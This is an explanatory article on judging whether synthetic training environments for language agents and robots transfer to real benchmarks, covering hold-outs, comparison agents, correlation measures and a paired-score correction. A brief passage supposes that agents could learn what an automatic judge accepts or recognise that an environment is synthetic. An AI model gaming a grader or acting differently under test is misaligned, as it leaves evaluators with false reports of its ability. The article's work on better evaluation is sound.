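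The language agents in the examples below have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most research on prediction comes from robotics. The methods should also apply to the much larger frontier systems of 2026, but the numerical results may not.

### Two questions, two answers

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL in 3,348 synthetic phone and desktop environments, then tested it on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, whose tasks run on working phone and desktop operating systems. They started RL once from the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and once from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT, partly on trajectories from AndroidWorld and OSWorld. The table shows success rates in percent. The last row shows a comparison agent trained with RL in AndroidWorld and OSWorld instead of the synthetic environments.

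| Agent | Synthetic phones | AndroidWorld | Synthetic desktops | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9 | 47.6 | 39.3 | 33.9 |
| Base model + synthetic RL | 45.6 | 60.3 | 67.9 | 38.6 |
| SFT checkpoint | 43.1 | 63.8 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| SFT checkpoint + synthetic RL | 51.9 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 39.4 |
| SFT checkpoint + real RL | 43.8 | 66.7 | 56.4 | 48.3 |

Synthetic training helped the base model on all four tests. When training started from the SFT checkpoint, the synthetic scores rose by 8.8 and 16.4 points, but scores on the real benchmarks, AndroidWorld and OSWorld, fell by 4.0 and 3.2 points. The table has no error bars, so the falls may be noise, but neither real benchmark shows any sign of the improvement that the synthetic scores suggest.

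A synthetic environment can also be useful for training without being a good test. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine agents in the Habitat simulator to steer a wheeled robot to a goal, then tested them in a real room and in a 3D-scanned copy of it. With the simulator's original settings, success in the copy had almost no correlation with success in the room, partly because the simulated robot could slide along walls instead of stopping when it hit them. Yet the three agents trained with sliding did about as well in the real room as the best group trained without it. Both groups averaged 0.61 on a score that combines success with path length, although they also differed in how much motor noise the simulator added.

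### What to keep out of training

To show that synthetic training raises scores on real benchmarks, an experimenter first has to decide what to exclude from training. Holding out individual tasks is the weakest choice. Awadallah and colleagues, for example, removed overlapping tasks from the training and test sets for their synthetic applications, but both sets use the same six applications. A good score on that test set supports a claim about new tasks in familiar software.

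Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, measured how much harder a test becomes when whole groups of tasks are held out of training. ALFWorld's official test contains new tasks of the same six types as the training tasks. After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 94.1% of them. The researchers then divided the types into easy and hard, and trained the model only on the easy ones. It solved 86.3% of new easy tasks but 21.3% of hard ones.

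The hard tasks were both unfamiliar and more difficult, so the split alone doesn't show which property caused the drop. The official result suggests it was mostly unfamiliarity. The official test has 134 tasks, 61 of them hard, and a model that solves 94.1% fails about eight. Even if all eight were hard, the model would have solved 87% of the hard tasks, so it can evidently learn them when its training includes their types.

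Gao and colleagues also kept some groups out of all training, in this case capability groups made up of skills such as filling in forms or setting reminders. The synthetic scores in the first table come from 160 phone tasks and 140 desktop tasks in these held-out groups. But training and test still had a lot in common, because coding agents adapted both from the same few base operating systems and the same language model judged success in both. This may be why the synthetic desktop score rose by 16.4 points without any gain on OSWorld.

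| Held out | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|
| Individual tasks | Types of task, environments, generator and grader |
| Task groups | Environments, generator and grader |
| Whole environments | Generator and grader |
| Generator and grader | General features of websites, phones or desktops |

Results on two web benchmarks hint at how much the generator matters. Gao and colleagues built their synthetic environments by extending the method that Weblica, another project, uses to generate websites. Synthetic training raised their agents' scores on Weblica's own benchmark by 8.5 points from the base model and 8.9 from the SFT checkpoint. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, scores rose 3.7 points from the base model but fell 1.1 from the SFT checkpoint. Live websites may be harder to improve on, so this comparison doesn't isolate the generator's effect. An experimenter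 could isolate it by training one agent with each of two generators and testing both agents on sites from both, as in a transfer matrix.

### Comparison agents

Comparing the trained agent with the base model gives the total effect of the extra training, but not the reason for it. The agent may only have learned how to write actions in the format the harness expects, which almost any agent training would teach. Two more agents help to separate the causes. One gets the same amount of synthetic training in unrelated environments, and the other gets training in real environments that costs the same. Suppose the results are:

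| Training | Score on the real benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% |
| Unrelated synthetic environments | 46% |
| Relevant synthetic environments | 50% |
| Real environments, same budget | 53% |

In this example, synthetic training raised the score by 10 points, but training on unrelated environments would have raised it by 6, so only 4 points are due to the relevance of the synthetic environments. Although the synthetic training helped, the money would have been better spent on real environments.

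Few studies include all three comparisons. Awadallah and colleagues trained a control on unrelated sites, but gave it much less training than the main agent.

An equal budget is also different from an equal number of rollouts. Suppose a rollout costs $2 in a real environment and 20 cents in a synthetic one, and building the synthetic environments costs $4,000. A budget of $10,000 then buys 5,000 real rollouts or 30,000 synthetic ones. An experiment that gave both agents 5,000 rollouts would hide the main advantage of synthetic environments, that their rollouts are cheaper.

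The real environments used for training should also differ from those in the test. The comparison agent in the first table trained in AndroidWorld and OSWorld, so it was tested in-domain, unlike the agent trained on synthetic tasks. The comparison agent also had fewer training tasks, about 6,000 compared with 16,300. Its higher scores show that practice in the test environment helps, but not that real environments are generally better for training.

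### Fixing the harness and checking for overlap

All the agents should run in the same harness. In the study by Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, one version of the harness retrieves two expert solutions to similar tasks and puts them in the prompt. The table shows how often Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved ALFWorld's hard tasks before and after SFT on the easy ones.

| | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain |
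|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 0.0% | 34.4% | 34.4 |
| With retrieval | 47.5% | 67.2% | 19.7 |

Comparing the base model without retrieval to the fine-tuned model with retrieval would give a gain of 67.2 points, most of which does not come from fine-tuning. Even when both models use the same harness, the gain is 34.4 points with one harness and 19.7 with another, so reports should state which harness was used for each result.

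Retrieval can also put held-out material into the agent's prompt during testing. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues kept hard tasks out of the model's training data, but the examples retrieved for its prompt included expert solutions to other hard tasks. They did this on purpose because they were studying how agents use past experience. A study of transfer, however, has to check both the agent's memory and its training data for overlap with the test.

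The check should also cover earlier stages of training. AndroidWorld and OSWorld were new environments for Gao and colleagues' base model, but not for their SFT checkpoint. This may explain why synthetic training helped only the base model on those benchmarks. The SFT checkpoint had probably already learned much of what it could from the synthetic environments, and it had more existing skill that further training could damage.

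Finally, researchers should choose the test environments before training and report the result for each one. From the SFT checkpoint, synthetic training changed the scores on six outside benchmarks as follows:

| Benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|
| iOSWorld (iPhone tasks) | +9.5 |
| Weblica (websites) | +8.9 |
| MM-ToolSandBox (tools and images) | +1.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | −1.1 |
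| OSWorld (desktop) | −3.2 |
| AndroidWorld (Android phones) | −4.0 |

The average change is +1.9 points, but the training would look like a clear success on the first two benchmarks alone and harmful on the last two alone. Gao and colleagues report all six, so readers can see that the gains were largest where the checkpoint had little earlier experience, such as on iPhones.

### Measuring how well synthetic scores predict real ones

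The usual way to measure how well synthetic scores predict real ones is to run several agents in both settings and correlate their scores. Kadian and colleagues did this with 45 attempts per agent in each setting and found a correlation of only 0.18 between success rates. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulated room, while their success in the real room varied widely, so the simulated scores could not separate good agents from bad ones.

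When the simulator was changed so that the robot stopped on contact with a wall, the correlation rose to 0.844. On the score that includes path length, the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from nine. The 405 real attempts took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones took less than a minute, so a simulator this accurate would save a lot of time.

But nine agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first correlation and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also compared 22 combinations of settings on the same nine agents and kept the best, so the correlation for new agents would probably be lower than 0.844. The improvement is more credible than it would be from the numbers alone, because there was a physical reason to remove the sliding.

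#### Correlation, rank violations and calibration

Correlation can also hide important errors. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that Pearson correlation measures only how closely the scores follow a straight line, and that noise can change it a lot when the agents have similar real scores. Rank correlation doesn't depend on a straight-line relationship, but it counts swapping two agents that differ by 1 point as much as swapping two that differ by 30.

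They propose a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each agent, find all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real scores. MMRV is the average of these values over all the agents, counting zero for an agent with no violations:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × Vᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of agents, Rᵢ is agent i's real score, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts agents i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better.

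Neither correlation nor MMRV measures calibration, which is whether a synthetic score of 70% means a real score of about 70%. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, reports a simple measure of this, the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated score minus the real one. The next table compares three invented simulators on the same three agents.

| | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
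|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 50% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Agent C | 55% | 65% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mean bias error | | +16.7 points | +21.7 points | +29.2 points |

X and Y each rank one pair of agents in the wrong order, so they have the same rank correlation. But X swaps two agents that are nearly equal, while Y ranks an agent with a 20% success rate above one with 50%. MMRV distinguishes the two. Z scores perfectly on the first three measures but has the worst calibration. It also halves every difference, so a training method that raised agent A's success rate to agent B's would appear to add 15 points instead of 30.

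Li and colleagues aim to preserve the ranking rather than the exact scores, which is reasonable for someone choosing between robots. A transfer study should also report calibration and, ideally, how well the gain from training on the synthetic benchmark predicts the gain on the real one.

#### Agreement depends on what changes

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five robot-control models and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. In one simulator, VLA-Arena, the five models ranked in the same order as on the real robot when the wording changed (a rank correlation of 1.0), but the two rankings had no correlation when the appearance changed. REALM had the highest average correlation of the three simulators, at 0.70.

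With five models, a single correlation of 0.70 or higher would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The averages over four kinds of change are stronger evidence, but they all use the same five models.

The study also checked whether the changes that were hardest in each simulator were also hardest on the real robot. New objects caused the most difficulty on the real robot and in REALM, but layout changes caused more in VLA-Arena. The same check would be useful for language agents. In the sandbox study by Lv and colleagues, reversing the order of tools hurt performance more than renaming them, but nobody has shown that this is also true in deployed software.

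Another common choice is to pool results from several tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) does this because it has only four methods per task, which makes rank correlations unstable. Pooling can produce a high correlation just because some tasks are hard in both settings. Suppose agents A and B score 80% and 90% on a real easy task, and 10% and 20% on a real hard one. If the simulator swaps their scores on both tasks, the pooled correlation is still 0.96, even though the simulator ranks the worse agent first on both. *H2RBench* therefore also reports a version of MMRV that compares methods within each task.

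### Why the correlation can break during training

Even if synthetic and real scores correlate strongly across different models, synthetic scores may not track one model's real progress as it trains in the simulator. Different models vary a lot in general ability, and greater ability helps in both settings. Checkpoints of one model have nearly the same general ability, so more of the difference between their synthetic scores can come from tricks that work only in the simulator.

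A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. It treats each synthetic score as the sum of general skill and skill that is useful only in the simulator, and each real score as the sum of the same general skill and skill that is useful only in the real setting. It assumes that these three kinds of skill vary independently.

| Standard deviation, in points | Different models | Checkpoints of one model |
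|---|---|---|
| General skill | 15 | 2 |
| Simulator-only skill | 5 | 8 |
| Real-only skill | 5 | 2 |
| Correlation between synthetic and real scores | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The first correlation is 15² / (15² + 5²). The second is 2² / (8.2 × 2.8), where 8.2 and 2.8 are the standard deviations of the two scores. If training also damaged real-only skills, the second correlation could be negative.

Some skills work only in a simulator, such as wall-sliding in Habitat. Kadian and colleagues found that agents had learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles, sometimes taking paths shorter than the best legal route. More training would probably have made the agents better at sliding and raised their simulated scores, but this would not help a robot that stops when it hits a wall. Language agents could similarly learn what an automatic judge accepts, or learn to recognise that an environment is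 synthetic.

The results from Gao and colleagues fit the same explanation. Across all five agents in the first table, the correlation between the synthetic phone score and AndroidWorld is 0.75, mostly because the base model did badly on both. Among the four trained agents, it is −0.72. For desktops, excluding the base model changes the correlation from 0.26 to −0.64. Four agents are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results show how one weak model can create a correlation that disappears among the agents a developer is choosing between.

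The robot study is a partial counterexample. Fine-tuning all five models a little in REALM raised the average rank correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875. The models had trained on much broader data, so the fine-tuning probably helped them adjust to the simulator's graphics and physics. But the researchers warn that too much fine-tuning can make a model repeat fixed movements and hide how well it generalises. They also compared five different models rather than successive checkpoints of one model.

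A developer who uses synthetic scores to choose a checkpoint should therefore measure the correlation between synthetic and real scores on checkpoints trained in the same way. Running five or six saved checkpoints on a small set of real tasks would at least show whether real scores stop rising while synthetic scores keep rising. Those real tasks then count as validation data, so the final test needs different ones.

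### Correcting synthetic scores with a few real tasks

Synthetic tests cost less than real ones but give biased estimates of real performance. Results from a small number of tasks that exist in both forms can correct this bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

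Suppose an agent attempts N synthetic tasks and has an average score of S̄. It also attempts n other tasks in both their real and synthetic versions, with scores Rᵢ and Sᵢ. The corrected estimate of its real score is the synthetic mean plus the mean paired difference:

estimate = S̄ + (1/n) × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)

To see why this works, let μ_S and μ_R be the agent's true success rates on the synthetic and real versions of all the tasks. On average, the first term equals μ_S and the second equals μ_R − μ_S, so their sum equals μ_R, however biased the synthetic tasks are. This requires both sets of tasks to be random samples from the same population. If the experimenter pairs only the tasks that are easy to copy, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

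For example, suppose an agent solves 70% of 2,000 synthetic tasks. On 100 paired tasks, it succeeds 68 times in the synthetic version and 52 times in the real one. The mean difference is −16 points, so the estimated real success rate is 70 − 16 = 54%. Equivalently, we can add 2 points to the real score of 52%, because the agent did 2 points worse on the paired synthetic tasks than on the full set, which suggests that the paired tasks were slightly harder than average.

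#### How much does the correction help?

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the two versions of a task have the same outcome. If σ²_S is the variance of a synthetic result and σ²_D the variance of a paired difference, then:

standard error = √(σ²_S / N + σ²_D / n)

The totals of 68 and 52 successes are compatible with different amounts of agreement:

| Outcome on the 100 pairs | Weaker agreement | Stronger agreement |
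|---|---|---|
| Success in both versions | 48 | 52 |
| Success only in the synthetic version | 20 | 16 |
| Success only in the real version | 4 | 0 |
| Failure in both versions | 28 | 32 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 4.7 points | 3.8 points |

In the first case, σ²_D is 0.24 − 0.16² = 0.214, because 24 of the 100 differences are +1 or −1 and their mean is −0.16. Dividing this by 100 and adding 0.21 / 2,000 gives a variance of 0.00225, or a standard error of 4.7 points. The standard error from the 100 real results alone is 5.0 points, so adding the 2,000 synthetic tasks reduces it only as much as adding about 11 real tasks would. In the second case, the reduction is equivalent to adding about 72 real tasks.

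Adding more synthetic tasks would barely help in either case, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the pairs. Badithela and colleagues report needing 20% to 25% fewer real robot trials, but describe one case where the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

The correction can even make the estimate less precise. ShopGym's synthetic shops gave a different outcome from the live ones in 26.8% of matched runs. If the mismatches went equally in both directions, σ²_D would be 0.268. A pass-or-fail result on a real task has a variance of at most 0.25, so using the real results alone would be more precise.

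A weighted estimate avoids this problem by adding only part of the correction to the real score. In the weaker case, the best weight is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 52 + 0.58 × 2 = 53.2% and lowers the standard error to about 4.2 points. When outcomes on the synthetic and real versions are unrelated, the best weight is zero and the synthetic results have no effect.

#### Each agent needs its own correction

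Training can widen the gap between synthetic and real scores, so the correction for the base model may not fit the trained agent. Suppose the agent in the example scored 50% on synthetic tasks and 45% on real ones before training. Subtracting the same 5 points from its synthetic score of 70% after training would give a real score of 65%, a gain of 20 points. The trained agent's own pairs give a real score of 54%, a gain of 9 points.

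Both agents should therefore attempt the same paired tasks. The experimenter can then apply the formula directly to the gain, using the change on each synthetic task and on its real version. Training must exclude both versions of each paired task, because practice on the synthetic versions would make the paired tasks unrepresentative of the rest.

### When the real benchmark is wrong

Real benchmarks have faults too, yet all these methods treat the real result as the truth. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in frontier models' training data.

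At least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent whose coding improves will often get no credit for it on these problems, which makes transfer look weaker than it is. A model that remembers the published fix could pass the same tests, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. Adding more tasks or attempts does not reduce either error.

Such errors carry through the paired correction into the estimate. If the real graders in the example wrongly rejected six correct attempts, the agent should have had 58 real successes instead of 52, and the estimate should have been 60% instead of 54%. The standard error would not reflect this six-point error.

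Mismatched pairs show where to start looking. If an agent succeeds only in the synthetic version, it may have failed to transfer, but the real test may also be faulty or the website may have blocked the agent. If it succeeds only in the real version, the synthetic copy may be broken, which Zhang and colleagues found to be a serious possibility with unchecked environments. In the weaker case above, a person would have to inspect 24 mismatched tasks. They should also inspect a random sample of the other 76, because correcting only the mismatches would make the synthetic test look more accurate than it is.
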